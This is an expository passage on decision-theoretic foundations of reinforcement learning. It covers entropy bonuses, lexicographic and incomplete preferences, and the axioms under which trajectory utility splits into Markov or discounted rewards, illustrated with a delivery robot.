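Independence also conflicts with a common technique in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error to collect reward. Instead of always taking the best action, many such programs follow a softmax policy, which selects action x with a probability proportional to exp(βQ(x)). Q(x) is the value of taking x and carrying on from there, and a higher β means less randomness. The value of a situation then includes an entropy bonus:

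V = Σ π(x)·Q(x) + H(π)/β, where H(π) = −Σ π(x)·log π(x).

The bonus grows as the policy π spreads its choices more evenly. Suppose the ramp is open again, the grit is gone, and the robot must choose before seeing the weather between the ramp (worth 0.9), the stairs (0.8) and staying at the depot (0.6). If β is 10, it chooses them with probabilities of 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04 after rounding, and the weighted average is 0.864. The bonus adds 0.071, for a total of 0.935. But if this random choice is a lottery, independence requires its value to equal the weighted average, 0.864. The total is even higher than the ramp's 0.9, although under independence no mixture can be better than its best component.

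*Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (Pitis, 2026) resolves the conflict by limiting where independence applies. It imposes all four axioms on lotteries over "base prospects", in which the agent follows a deterministic plan and all randomness comes from the environment. Independence therefore covers the weather on the stairs, which is chance, but the axioms leave open the value of the robot's random selection of a route, which is choice. Pitis argues that the bonus is the value of being able to do something else, an ability the agent keeps when it selects its own action but lacks when an external draw determines the action.

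Limiting independence makes room for the bonus but doesn't produce it. An agent that always takes the best action obeys the same axioms for base prospects. To derive the softmax policy and the bonus, Pitis assumes consistent planning over time, extends the resulting relation between present and future values to situations in which the agent randomises, and adds two pairs of conditions:

- The ratio of the probabilities of two actions depends only on the difference between their values, and better actions are more likely.
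- The probability of an action depends only on how much value the agent would lose if that action were removed, and improving an action never makes the whole set of options worse.

The first pair gives the softmax formula. With at least three actions, the ratio for x and z must be the product of the ratios for x and y and for y and z. Since the corresponding differences in value add, the ratio must be an exponential function of the difference. The second pair fixes the bonus. Pitis proves that removing an action with probability π must lower the total by −log(1−π)/β. For the robot, staying at the depot has a probability of 0.035, so removing it lowers the total by about 0.0036, from 0.935 to 0.931. With weighted averages alone, removing this poor option would have raised the value from 0.864 to 0.873.

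Pitis acknowledges that his result depends heavily on the condition on removed actions, and that he assumes choosing has value. This assumption is substantial, because two policies that lead to the same probabilities of the same trajectories can now differ in value, depending on whether the agent or its environment did the randomising. That contradicts the assumption we made when we turned policies into lotteries, that only the lottery matters. If the robot's random-number generator will determine the action anyway, it is hard to see what value there is in being able to deviate but never doing so. Pitis also proves that the reward the agent collects, excluding the bonus, never falls as β rises, so the randomness brings no gain in reward.

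The condition on probability ratios fails when options resemble each other. In one of Pitis's examples, a language model chooses among eleven equally valuable responses, ten of which are paraphrases of one another. A softmax policy selects a paraphrase 91% of the time and the remaining response 9% of the time. Counting the paraphrases as a single option would change these probabilities, even though the responses would be just as valuable as before.

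## What happens without continuity or completeness?

Giving up continuity or completeness preserves more of the theorem than giving up independence, because the agent still evaluates a lottery by averaging utility over its trajectories. Without continuity, each trajectory gets a list of numbers instead of one. Without completeness, the agent has a set of utility functions instead of a single one.

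### A penny and a risk of death

The usual objection to continuity involves three outcomes: living with an extra penny, living without it, and dying today. Most people rank them in that order. Continuity then requires some gamble between the penny and death to be as good as living without the penny. So there must be some risk of death you would accept for a penny, which many people find absurd.

The usual reply is that people already take such risks. Someone who crosses a busy road to buy slightly cheaper milk accepts a small chance of dying for a small gain. The axiom also allows the acceptable risk to be arbitrarily small. If death is 10¹² times as bad as a penny is good, the acceptable risk of death for a penny is about one in 10¹².

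This reply shows that ordinary behaviour fits the axiom, but not that refusing the risk would be irrational. No finite number of refusals could refute continuity either, since a person who turns down a risk of one in a billion might accept one in a trillion. Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel (1989), in *An Overview of Lexicographic Choice Under Uncertainty*, report the suspicion that theorists assumed continuity more for mathematical convenience than because people behave that way. Money pumps also support continuity less than they support the other axioms, since an agent that pays to remove a tiny risk of death at least gets the lower risk it paid for.

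Continuity rules out a trajectory so bad that no gain can make up for any chance of it, however small. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) instead assume that such an outcome exists, in an axiom called Safety First. If d is the unsafe outcome and L and M are any lotteries without it, then εd + (1−ε)L is worse than M for every ε above 0, even if L is the best safe lottery and M the worst.

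### Utilities with several components

Melvin Hausner showed in 1954 that preferences over lotteries satisfy completeness, transitivity and independence, with or without continuity, exactly when a vector of utilities represents them lexicographically. The agent compares lotteries by the expected value of the first component, and considers each later component only if all the earlier ones tie. With only one component, this is the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem.

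For n trajectories, n−1 components are always enough. Blume and colleagues sketch a proof:

1. Because its probabilities add up to 1, a lottery is a point in a space of n−1 dimensions.
2. By independence, the differences L − M for which L ≻ M form a convex cone that doesn't contain zero.
3. A plane through zero can therefore have the whole cone on one side, apart from differences that lie in the plane itself. This plane gives the first utility.
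4. The differences in the plane are ties for the first utility. They fill a space with fewer dimensions, where we repeat the argument to get the second utility.

The dimensions run out after at most n−1 rounds. The robot's four trajectories therefore allow up to three components. A designer who minimises the chance of d, then the chance of c, then the chance of b uses all three. *A Study of Lexicographic Expected Utility* derives the levels differently, by sorting the intervals between lotteries into classes.

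With two components, the representation is unique up to these changes:

u₁ becomes α₁u₁ + β₁, and u₂ becomes α₂u₂ + κu₁ + β₂,

where α₁ and α₂ are positive and the other numbers can be anything. We may add any multiple of u₁ to u₂ because u₂ matters only when the expected values of u₁ are equal, and then the addition is the same on both sides. We may not add u₂ to u₁, since this would let speed compensate for safety. With more components, each one may take on multiples of those before it.

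### No broken parcel first

Return to the designer who puts safety first, and suppose that this designer finds b exactly as good as ¾a + ¼c. We can then give a the utility (0, 1), b (0, 0.75), c (0, 0) and d (−1, 0):

| Policy | Lottery | First component | Second component |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Stairs" | 0.8a + 0.2d | −0.2 | 0.8 |
| "Ramp" | b | 0 | 0.75 |
| "Stairs only if dry" | 0.7a + 0.3c | 0 | 0.7 |

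"Ramp" is best, "stairs only if dry" is second, and "stairs" is last despite having the highest second component. The second component of d carries no information, because if we subtract 100 times the first component from the second, d becomes (−1, 100) and every ranking stays the same.

The second component mattered here only because two policies had the same chance of a fall, zero. If the parcel breaks on the ramp once in a million runs, "stairs only if dry" becomes better than "ramp", regardless of when either delivers. If dry stairs carry some risk too, the best policy is for the robot to leave every parcel at the depot. Estimated risks almost never tie exactly, so in practice the first component decides nearly every choice.

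Preferences can be intransitive if safety takes priority over speed except when risks differ by less than one in a million. Suppose three policies have risks of 0, 0.8 and 1.6 in a million, and each is faster than the one before. The third is preferred to the second, and the second to the first, because each is faster and the difference in risk is below the threshold. But the first is preferred to the third, because the difference between their risks is above the threshold and the first is safer.

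An ordinary utility can reproduce the designer's ranking in a particular case if a large enough penalty is subtracted from d's utility. For the three policies in the table, any penalty above 0.5 is enough. To make the robot stay at the depot rather than use a ramp with a one-in-a-million risk, the penalty has to be about 750,000. Smaller risks need larger penalties, so no single penalty works for all lotteries. Shakerinava and colleagues accept that ordinary rewards may be enough when the environment is known and fixed.

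Economists have used the same structure to model choices about money. Blume and colleagues describe John Chipman's model of an investor who first minimises the chance of bankruptcy and then maximises expected wealth. Chipman offered another version, in which the investor first maximises the chance of reaching some target wealth, to explain why people buy both insurance and lottery tickets.

### Lexicographic Markov decision processes

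A Markov decision process is a model in which the chance of the next state depends only on the present state and action. Shakerinava and colleagues extend Hausner's theorem to such processes, with sequences of events as the outcomes. They keep completeness, transitivity and independence, and add an axiom called Memorylessness. For each event e, one of two things must hold:

- Putting e at the start of any two lotteries leaves their ranking unchanged.
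- Putting e at the start makes all lotteries equally good, so that nothing after e matters.

These axioms hold, according to the theorem, exactly when there is a lexicographic utility with

u(e followed by τ) = r(e) + Γ(e)·u(τ).

Here r(e) is a vector of rewards, one for each component. If nothing after e matters, Γ(e) is the zero matrix. Otherwise, it is a matrix of the kind Hausner's uniqueness result allows, with positive numbers on the diagonal and zeros above it. This form follows because, when e leaves rankings unchanged, u(e followed by τ) is another utility for the same preferences over τ, so it must be related to u(τ) in the way Hausner's result requires.

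The theorem is too strong as printed, because the number of components need not be finite. A counterexample is an agent that can only wait, for any number of minutes, before its run ends. It prefers the lottery with the higher chance of waiting zero minutes, breaks ties by the higher chance of waiting one minute, then two, and so on without end. Adding a minute at the start of every run doesn't change any ranking, so the agent obeys all four axioms, but no finite list of components represents its preferences. Blume and colleagues note that infinitely many outcomes may need infinitely many levels unless one adds another axiom.

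The problem doesn't arise when there is only one kind of unsafe outcome. If Safety First holds and the safe lotteries obey continuity, two components are enough. The first is minus the probability that the run ever becomes unsafe, and the second adds up the rewards only for runs that stay safe.

Shakerinava and colleagues then prove that, as with ordinary rewards, if there are finitely many states and actions, some deterministic policy that depends only on the current state is optimal from every starting state. The proof assumes that the diagonal entries of Γ are below 1, so that later rewards count for less. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the safety-first case, where the first entry is 1 because a late accident is as bad as an early one. The result still holds there if the second component is discounted, because we can keep only the actions that minimise the chance of ever becoming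 unsafe and then solve an ordinary problem with those actions.

In constrained problems, by contrast, the best policy may randomise. Suppose the designer allows a chance of a fall of at most 0.1 and, within that limit, maximises the chance of arriving on time. "Stairs" is too risky, "ramp" is never on time, and "stairs only if dry" is on time with probability 0.7. A fair coin between "stairs" and "stairs only if dry" gives 0.75a + 0.15c + 0.1d, which is just within the limit and better than any of the three. Shakerinava and colleagues explain the contrast by noting that constrained objectives violate both independence and continuity, while lexicographic ones violate only continuity. The simple form of optimal policies therefore doesn't depend on continuity.

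### Tiny probabilities of huge values

An agent that obeys continuity can still make choices that depend on tiny probabilities, if its utility has no upper limit. Suppose each delivered parcel adds 1 to the designer's utility, however many there are. A stranger asks for the robot's next 100 deliveries and promises 10¹² deliveries in return. The designer thinks there is one chance in a billion that the stranger will keep the promise. The promise has an expected utility of 1,000, which is more than the 100 given up, so the designer should accept the offer. If the designer thinks the chance is a thousand times smaller, the stranger can promise a thousand times as much. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging.

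Under Safety First, one outcome outweighs everything else, however small its probability. If utility has no upper limit, no single outcome does this, but at any probability above zero, some outcome is good enough to outweigh a given sure gain. In both cases, the agent's choices depend on remote possibilities whose probabilities nobody can estimate well. If utility has no lower limit, sufficiently bad disasters have the same effect.

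The four axioms allow this as long as each lottery has finitely many possible trajectories. A bounded utility prevents it. If all utilities lie between 0 and 1, a one-in-a-billion chance can change expected utility by at most a billionth. The drawback is that if 1,000 deliveries have a utility of 0.999 and zero deliveries have a utility of 0, the designer must prefer 1,000 for certain to a 99.8% chance of any larger number and a 0.2% chance of none.

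### Telling incomparability from indifference

We now restore continuity and drop completeness. Suppose the designer can't say whether a late delivery (b) is better than leaving the parcel at the depot (c), because a late parcel would interrupt a meeting. The designer may be indifferent between the two or unable to compare them.

We can test whether the designer is indifferent between b and c by improving b slightly. Let b⁺ be the same late delivery as b, but a minute earlier, which the designer clearly prefers to b. If b and c were equally good, transitivity would make b⁺ better than c. So a designer who still can't say which of b⁺ and c is better was not indifferent between b and c. *Money-Pump Arguments* calls such an improvement a sweetening. The test shows only that the designer's stated preferences are incomplete, since the designer might arrive at a ranking after more thought.

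### Many utilities instead of one

Robert Aumann thought completeness was perhaps the most questionable of the axioms, and hard to accept even as a standard of rationality. In *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, Aumann (1962) dropped it and used a utility whose expected value is higher for L than for M whenever the agent prefers L to M. The converse fails because the utility also ranks lotteries that the agent can't compare. In a correction to the paper, Aumann (1964) withdrew one of its theorems as stated. The theorem does hold if finitely many linear functions define the preferences, or if one assumes a stronger form of continuity.

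To represent what the agent can't compare, we need more than one utility. Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok proved the main theorem in 2004, and Danan, Gajdos and Tallon (2014), in *Harsanyi's aggregation theorem with incomplete preferences*, state it for finitely many outcomes. Suppose the agent finds every lottery at least as good as itself and obeys transitivity, independence and a slightly strengthened continuity axiom. Then there is a set of utilities such that

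L ≿ M exactly when U(L) ≥ U(M) for every utility in the set.

This is the two managers' unanimity rule, with utilities in place of the managers. Conversely, any set of utilities gives preferences that obey these axioms.

A utility in the set may give two lotteries the same expected value even though the agent strictly prefers one of them. Gorno (2017) shows in *A strict expected multi-utility theorem* that we can always choose the set so that this never happens, which makes every member a utility of Aumann's kind. *Elementary non-Archimedean utility theory* also drops continuity for some outcomes, using Aumann's result to represent incomplete preferences when some outcomes are incommensurably better or worse than others.

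The set of utilities is less tightly determined than a single vNM utility. We can rescale each member separately. We can also add a weighted average of two members without changing the preferences represented, because it ranks two lotteries the same way whenever both members agree on the ranking. Danan and colleagues show that two convex sets represent the same preferences exactly when they generate the same collection after we take all non-negative multiples of their utilities, add every possible constant, and include all limits.

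For the robot, let every utility in the set give a the value 1, b 0.9 and d 0, while c may have any value from 0.3 to 0.95. Fixing a and d removes the freedom to rescale, so the preferences determine this range. An interviewer could find its ends with the standard gamble. The designer finds c at least as good as pa + (1−p)d when p is at most 0.3, finds the gamble at least as good as c when p is at least 0.95, and can't compare the two in between. Expected utility changes linearly with the value of c, so we need to check only the two ends:

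| Policy | Expected utility if u(c) = 0.3 | Expected utility if u(c) = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| "Stairs" | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| "Ramp" | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| "Stairs only if dry" | 0.79 | 0.985 |

"Ramp" is better than "stairs", and no other pair is comparable. "Stairs only if dry" beats "ramp" if u(c) is above 2/3 and beats "stairs" if u(c) is above 1/3, but the range of u(c) includes values on both sides of each threshold. The designer can therefore reject "stairs" but has no preference-based reason to choose one of the other two over the other. If the range began at 0.35 instead of 0.3, "stairs only if dry" would also be better than "stairs".

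The same mathematics applies when a designer has complete preferences but an interviewer has learned only some of them. Danan and colleagues cite such partial knowledge, along with indecision, as a reason to study incomplete preferences. In their extension of Harsanyi's theorem, a planner's preferences can be complete even if every individual's are incomplete, or vice versa.

### Trading down

The main argument for completeness is that incomplete preferences leave an agent open to exploitation. Let b⁻ be a late delivery with a scratched box, and let its utility be 0.89. The designer prefers b to b⁻ but can't compare either with c. Suppose the robot is about to deliver late (b), and the caretaker offers to have it stay at the depot instead (c). The designer doesn't object, since c isn't worse than b. The caretaker then offers to replace c with b⁻, and the designer doesn't object to that either.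 The designer ends up with b⁻ but would have preferred to keep b.

The designer could have refused, because each swap was permissible but not required. One way to strengthen the argument is to add a principle of caution, under which agents should avoid situations where a permissible choice could leave them worse off and no choice could leave them better off. Critics reply that an agent can enter such a situation and make the harmless choice.

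The designer needs a rule for choosing over time. Accepting a swap only when the new option is strictly better stops the trade above, but it can forgo a sure gain. If the caretaker offers c for b and will later offer b⁺ for c, a designer following this rule refuses the first swap and never gets b⁺.

*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* sets a higher standard, called opportunism, under which an agent never accepts a sure loss or gives up a sure gain. As part of work on AI agents that stay willing to be shut down, it proposes a choice rule and derives conditions under which agents with incomplete preferences meet this standard. A simple rule of this type is to compare the results of whole plans at the start, discard any plan with a worse result than another, choose one of the rest and stick to it. With b⁻ on offer, the designer rules out swapping twice and chooses b or c. With b⁺ on offer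 instead, the designer rules out keeping b and chooses c or b⁺.

A drawback of the rule is that it makes choices depend on past options, as Machina's reply about independence does. After choosing c, the designer must refuse b⁻, although the two are incomparable, because b was available earlier. Critics add that a designer who has chosen a plan behaves just like someone who had ranked the options all along. That is true within one decision problem, but the designer may choose b in one problem and c in the next without any change of preference.

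The exploitation argument is therefore weaker against incomplete preferences than against violations of independence, where the forward-looking designer paid the fee because of a strict preference. This affects the other axioms too, because in *Money-Pump Arguments* the argument for transitivity assumes completeness, the argument for independence assumes both, and the argument for continuity assumes all three. If a choice rule makes it rational to leave some lotteries unranked, those arguments lose a premise.

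## When can utility over a trajectory be split into rewards for single steps?

If the designer's preferences obey all four axioms, the theorem gives each trajectory one number, but it doesn't relate that number to the trajectory's steps. Reinforcement learning programs usually learn from rewards, which are numbers attached to single steps, and try to maximise their expected sum. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of the field, proposed that we can describe all goals and purposes in this way, an idea known as the reward hypothesis.

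Whether the hypothesis is true depends on what counts as a goal. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh point out that it is trivially true if a goal is a rule that names one action for each state. We can give a reward of 1 for the named action and −1 for any other. The agent then learns to follow the rule, but the rewards may misrank two policies that both break it. Preferences between lotteries rank all policies, so they are harder to express as rewards.

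### A reward that depends on the whole past

One kind of reward always works. Let h be the trajectory so far, and h·t the same trajectory with one more step, t. Bowling and colleagues define the reward for t as the change in utility:

r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h).

If a trajectory with no steps has utility 0, these rewards add up to the utility of the whole trajectory. For example, if the utility is 0.2 after one step, 0.5 after two and 0.4 after three, the rewards are 0.2, 0.3 and −0.1, which add up to 0.4. A designer who has ranked only complete trajectories can instead give zero reward until the last step, then a reward equal to the full utility.

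The drawback is that the same step can earn a different reward after each possible history. Computing the reward may require a complete record of the run, and what the agent learns about a step in one run may not apply in another. The more useful question is when a Markov reward, which depends only on the current transition, is enough.

### Left or right

Sometimes no such reward exists, even with two steps. Suppose a robot patrols a building with a left and a right corridor and makes two trips. The designer wants it to check both corridors, so a run has utility 1 if the two choices differ and 0 if they are the same. Let r₁ be the reward for the first choice and r₂ the reward for the second. Then we need:

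- r₁(left) + r₂(left) = 0
- r₁(right) + r₂(right) = 0
- r₁(left) + r₂(right) = 1
- r₁(right) + r₂(left) = 1

The left-hand sides of the first two equations have the same total as those of the last two, but the right-hand sides add up to 0 for the first two and 2 for the last two. The equations therefore imply 0 = 2, so no step-by-step sum fits. Replacing u with αu + β doesn't help, because the equations would then require 2β = 2α + 2β, which makes α zero.

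Rewards can still produce a good patrol. If the designer gives a reward of 1 for going left first and 1 for going right second, the robot does both. But "right, then left" gets a total of 0, while checking the same corridor twice gets 1, even though the designer considers "right, then left" as good as "left, then right".

The problem disappears if the state after the first trip includes which corridor the robot has checked, because the reward for the second trip can then depend on it.

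David Abel and colleagues found a similar limit for policies in 2021, which Bowling and colleagues describe. In one example, an agent has two states and two actions, and the acceptable policies are the two that choose different actions in the two states. If actions don't affect how often the agent visits each state, a policy's expected total reward is the sum of one term for each state, and each term depends only on the action chosen in that state. The two acceptable policies then have the same combined total as the two unacceptable ones, so they can't both have a higher expected reward than both unacceptable policies.

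Abel and colleagues' other kind of counterexample is less convincing. In it, one policy is acceptable and another is not, although the two differ only in a state neither reaches. No reward can separate them, but Bowling and colleagues reply that both policies lead to the same lottery and should therefore count as equally good.

### Preferences that ignore the past

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh add an earlier form of the last section's memorylessness axiom to the original four axioms. If a trajectory τ ends in the state where lotteries L and M start, the axiom requires that τ·L ≿ τ·M exactly when L ≿ M, where τ·L means τ followed by L. The preferences of the patrol's designer violate this axiom, because the designer prefers a right turn after a left turn and a left turn after a right turn.

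Preferences obey the five axioms exactly when each transition t has a reward r(t) and a positive multiplier m(t) such that

u(t·τ) = r(t) + m(t)·u(τ),

with utility 0 for the empty trajectory, whatever state it starts in. This is the lexicographic formula from the last section with a single component, and it follows from uniqueness in the same way. Putting t at the start of every trajectory in a lottery doesn't change their probabilities, so by memorylessness u(t·τ) is another vNM utility for the same preferences over what follows t. It must therefore equal αu(τ) + β with α > 0. Set m(t) = α and r(t) = β. Because the empty trajectory has utility 0, r(t) is the utility of t alone.

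If all continuations of t are equally good, any positive m(t) works. Conversely, the formula implies memorylessness, because multiplying the utilities of all continuations by a positive number and adding a constant preserves their order.

If utility were only ordinal, the proof would show only that u(t·τ) is an increasing function of u(τ), which needn't have the form r + m·u(τ). *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (Pitis, 2019) credits the economist Tjalling Koopmans with the first axiomatic treatment of discounted utility over time, in 1960. Koopmans studied streams of consumption without risk. Under his stationarity condition, a forerunner of memorylessness, the ranking of two streams that begin in the same way depends only on how they continue.

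With three steps, the formula gives a utility of r₁ + m₁r₂ + m₁m₂r₃, so each multiplier scales all later rewards. Earlier steps can therefore change how much later rewards count, but they can't change how possible futures are ranked.

The multipliers can make an agent prefer a trajectory even though each of its legs is worse on its own. Suppose a fast first leg has reward 1 and multiplier 0.5, and a slow one has reward 0 and multiplier 3. The second leg is worth 2 if it is smooth and 1 if it is bumpy. On their own, the agent prefers fast to slow and smooth to bumpy, but it prefers "slow, then bumpy", with utility 0 + 3 × 1 = 3, to "fast, then smooth", with utility 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2.

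Memorylessness also simplifies the search for a policy in a Markov decision process, because some optimal policy depends only on the current state, as long as every policy has a well-defined expected utility. An agent with past τ should maximise u(τ) + m(τ)·E[u(future)], where m(τ) is the product of the multipliers so far. Given the current state, the past affects neither the chances of different futures nor their ranking.

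### When rewards simply add up

Standard reinforcement learning without discounting has no multipliers. To remove them, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh replace memorylessness with a stronger axiom called additivity. Let τ₁ and τ₂ be two pasts that end in the same state, let L and M start in that state, and let N and K be any lotteries. If

p(τ₁·L) + (1−p)N ≿ p(τ₁·M) + (1−p)K,

the same must hold with τ₂ in place of τ₁, and vice versa. When N and K are the same, this is essentially memorylessness. When they differ, the agent weighs a better future in one branch of the gamble against a worse result in the other. Additivity requires that the past in the first branch doesn't affect this trade-off.

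To see why the multipliers must be 1, write ε for the empty trajectory. The lotteries ½τ + ½ε and ½ε + ½τ are identical, so the agent is indifferent between them. By additivity, it stays indifferent if we put t in front of the first item in each:

½(t·τ) + ½ε ∼ ½t + ½τ.

Comparing expected utilities gives r(t) + m(t)·u(τ) = r(t) + u(τ). So m(t) = 1 if some continuation τ has nonzero utility, and otherwise we can set m(t) = 1. The utility of a trajectory is then the sum of its rewards.

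Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh also discuss an alternative to additivity, which they trace to a 1976 chapter by Meyer and combine with memorylessness. Suppose τ₁ and τ₂ end in the same state, and τ₃ and τ₄ start there. The agent must be indifferent to swapping the second halves:

½(τ₁·τ₃) + ½(τ₂·τ₄) ∼ ½(τ₁·τ₄) + ½(τ₂·τ₃).

The patrol also violates this condition. A fair coin flip between "left, left" and "right, right" has expected utility 0, but swapping the second trips gives a fair coin flip between "left, right" and "right, left", which has expected utility 1.

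### Adding a constant to every reward

Adding β to the utility of every trajectory leaves all preferences unchanged, but adding a constant to every reward can change them, because longer trajectories receive it more often. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh prove that additive rewards are unique up to multiplication by a positive number.

Suppose each minute is one step with a reward of −1, and a delivery adds 10 in the last minute. The table shows what happens if the designer adds 2 to every reward or subtracts 5:

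| Run | Steps | Total reward | With 2 added per step | With 5 subtracted per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick delivery | 3 | 7 | 13 | −8 |
| Slow delivery | 6 | 4 | 16 | −26 |
| Immediate fall | 1 | −1 | 1 | −6 |

With the added 2, the robot prefers the slow delivery because every extra minute now earns a reward of 1. With 5 subtracted, it prefers to fall at once because falling ends the run soonest.

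Adding a constant c to every reward doesn't change preferences if all runs have the same length, or if runs never end and each reward counts γ times as much as the one before, for some fixed γ below 1. In the second case, the utility of every run rises by the same amount, c/(1−γ).

### When only the end state matters

For goals like winning at chess, where only the final result counts, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh propose an axiom called path-obliviousness, which is stronger than additivity. It requires that replacing the routes and starting points in part of a gamble doesn't change the agent's ranking, as long as the probabilities of the end states stay the same.

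If there is a state from which the agent can reach every other, this axiom gives

u(τ) = φ(end state) − φ(start state)

for some function φ, called a potential. To construct it, choose such a state s₀, give it potential 0, and let φ(s) be the utility of any trajectory from s₀ to s. The route doesn't matter, because the axiom makes all trajectories with the same start and end equally good. In particular, every round trip has utility 0.

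For the delivery robot, path-obliviousness would make arriving on time (a) and arriving late (b) equally good unless the state includes the arrival time.

Each axiom reduces how many numbers the designer must specify. Suppose there are 10 states and 2 actions, any action can lead from any state to any other or back to the same state, and all runs have five steps:

| Added to the four axioms | Utility of a trajectory | Numbers needed |
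|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Any number | 32,000,000 |
| Memorylessness | r(t) + m(t)·u(τ) | 400 |
| Additivity | Sum of rewards | 200 |
| Path-obliviousness | Difference in potential | 10 |

### Discounting

A multiplier between 0 and 1 is called a discount factor. Bowling and colleagues build discounting into an axiom called temporal γ-indifference. For each transition t there must be a discount γ(t) from 0 to 1 such that, for all lotteries A and B,

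[1/(1+γ(t))]·(t·A) + [γ(t)/(1+γ(t))]·B ∼ [1/(1+γ(t))]·(t·B) + [γ(t)/(1+γ(t))]·A.

Like the even mixtures used earlier to express equal gaps, this is a statement about utility differences. It means that

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t)·[u(A) − u(B)].

If γ(t) is 1 and a fair coin decides between two histories, A and B, the agent doesn't care whether t comes before A or before B. If γ(t) is ½, putting t before both histories halves the difference between their utilities.

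Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences obey this axiom and the original four exactly when u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)·u(h) for every history h, again with utility 0 for the empty history. The formula follows if we let B be the empty history. The theorem doesn't require a Markov environment. It covers total and average reward, where the discount is 1 at every step, ordinary discounting, where it is a constant below 1, and episodic tasks, where it is 0 when one episode ends and the next begins.

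The preferences determine the discount, so the designer doesn't choose it separately. Bowling and colleagues describe an algorithm that finds it by comparing doing t once with doing it twice. By the formula, u(t) = r(t) and u(t·t) = [1 + γ(t)]·r(t), so γ(t) = u(t·t)/u(t) − 1. If r(t) is zero, t has to be followed instead by something with nonzero utility.

Bowling and colleagues' axiom is equivalent to memorylessness if γ(t) can be any positive number. They claim that this also holds if γ(t) can be zero, but their proof assumes positive discounts, and the claim is false. If γ(t) = 0, t·A and t·B are equally good for all A and B, whereas memorylessness requires t·A to be better than t·B whenever A is better than B. An agent that starts afresh after each episode therefore violates memorylessness as Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh first stated it. The version in the last section avoids this by making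 an exception for events after which nothing matters.

### Walking along a cliff

Many reinforcement learning programs use the same discount at every step. Pitis shows that this excludes some reasonable preferences. An agent walks forever along a cliff with a high, a middle and a low path. At each step it can stay on its path or jump down one level, but it can never climb back up. Suppose it assigns these utilities:

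| Plan | Utility |
|---|---|
| Stay high forever | 50 |
| Stay in the middle forever | 0 |
| Stay low forever | 100 |
| Start high and jump down at each of the first two steps | 70 |
| Stay high for one step, then jump down twice | 60 |
| Start in the middle and jump down at once | 80 |
| Stay in the middle for one step, then jump down | 70 |

Let γ be the fixed discount. One step on the high path turns a future worth 70 into a plan worth 60, so its reward is 60 − 70γ. One step on the middle path turns 80 into 70, so its reward is 70 − 80γ. A reward r at every step has a total value of r/(1−γ). Staying in the middle forever must therefore be better than staying high forever by

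[(70 − 80γ) − (60 − 70γ)]/(1−γ) = 10.

The agent considers staying high better by 50. If rewards depend only on the path and the action, no fixed discount below 1 can represent these utilities.

Discounts that vary with the state and action can produce these utilities. Let a step on the high path have reward 25 and discount 0.5, and a step on the middle path have reward 0 and discount 0.875. On the high path, waiting one step then has utility 25 + 0.5 × 70 = 60, and staying forever has utility 25/(1−0.5) = 50. On the middle path, the utilities are 0.875 × 80 = 70 for waiting one step and 0 for staying forever.

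Pitis derives such discounts from preferences between prospects, each of which combines a state with a policy for the future. He avoids bare trajectories because it is unclear how to judge one in which the agent risked a disaster that didn't happen. Besides the vNM axioms, he assumes dynamic consistency, which requires an agent to rank two plans for after an action the same way just before and just after taking it. He also assumes that the distant future matters less and less. The value of taking action x in state s and then following a policy is

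R(s, x) + Γ(s, x)·E[value of the policy in the next state].

The factor Γ can even be above 1. Suppose the agent tries to stay high but slips to the middle path half the time, and then jumps down. Raise the factor for the high path to 1.2. The value V of this plan satisfies

V = 25 + 1.2 × (½V + ½ × 80),

so V = 182.5. If the agent never slipped, its total value would be infinite, but this has probability zero. Earlier theories by Meyer and Epstein excluded factors above 1 by requiring utilities to be bounded on all trajectories, including ones that the environment makes impossible.

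Pitis also proves that if an optimal policy exists, then for any fixed discount below 1 some Markov reward makes that policy optimal and gives every state its correct optimal value. Such a reward is enough for an agent that finds the optimal policy. In the cliff example, however, it gives staying in the middle forever a higher value than staying high forever, so a learner that never discovers the jumps would settle on the wrong path.

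### Utilities of total reward

Suppose now that steps have rewards, but the designer is cautious about their total. Let G be the total reward of a run and f(G) its utility, where f is increasing and may be curved. The four axioms allow any such f, but a curved f may make planning harder.

The usual method of planning backwards with one value for each state is called dynamic programming. It relies on what Richard Bellman called the principle of optimality, that the remaining part of an optimal plan must itself be optimal. Rosas, Hyland and Polani (2026), in *Generalised Bellman recurrence and three dualities in sequential decision-making*, give three conditions under which such recursion works:

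- The state contains everything the agent needs to predict what comes next.
- The value of a run can be built up step by step.
- The way the agent averages over uncertainty fits both.

The square root, f(G) = √G, fails the third condition. Suppose the robot must choose between 4 for certain and an even chance of 10 or nothing. If it has earned nothing so far, the certain 4 is better (an expected utility of 2 against 1.58). If it has already earned 100, the gamble is better (10.24 against 10.20). The right choice depends on past earnings, so one value for each state isn't enough.

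For past earnings x not to matter, f(x + G) and f(G) must rank lotteries over the remaining reward G in the same way. By the uniqueness of vNM utility,

f(x + y) = a(x) + b(x)·f(y), with b(x) > 0.

If f is smooth, differentiating with respect to y gives f′(x + y) = b(x)·f′(y). Setting y to 0 shows that b(x) = f′(x)/f′(0), so

f′(x + y)·f′(0) = f′(x)·f′(y).

Only constant and exponential functions f′ satisfy this for all x and y. Up to a positive affine transformation, f(G) must therefore be G, e^(kG) or −e^(−kG), with k > 0. The second is risk seeking and the third is risk averse. Rosas and colleagues report the same restriction, with the linear case as the limit when k goes to zero. The argument assumes that total rewards can take any value. If a run can only earn 0 or 1 in total, every increasing f is equivalent to a linear one.

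Exponential utility satisfies memorylessness but not additivity. If u(τ) = 1 − e^(−kG) and a step t earns g, then

u(t·τ) = (1 − e^(−kg)) + e^(−kg)·u(τ).

A step that earns more thus has a smaller multiplier, so later steps affect utility less. When rewards are discounted, an agent with exponential utility has to keep track of time. Later rewards add less to the total, so the agent's caution about them shrinks from k to kγ, kγ² and so on.

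For other functions f, the designer can add the total so far to the state, and dynamic programming works again. This makes the problem larger, because the robot needs a value for every combination of state and total.

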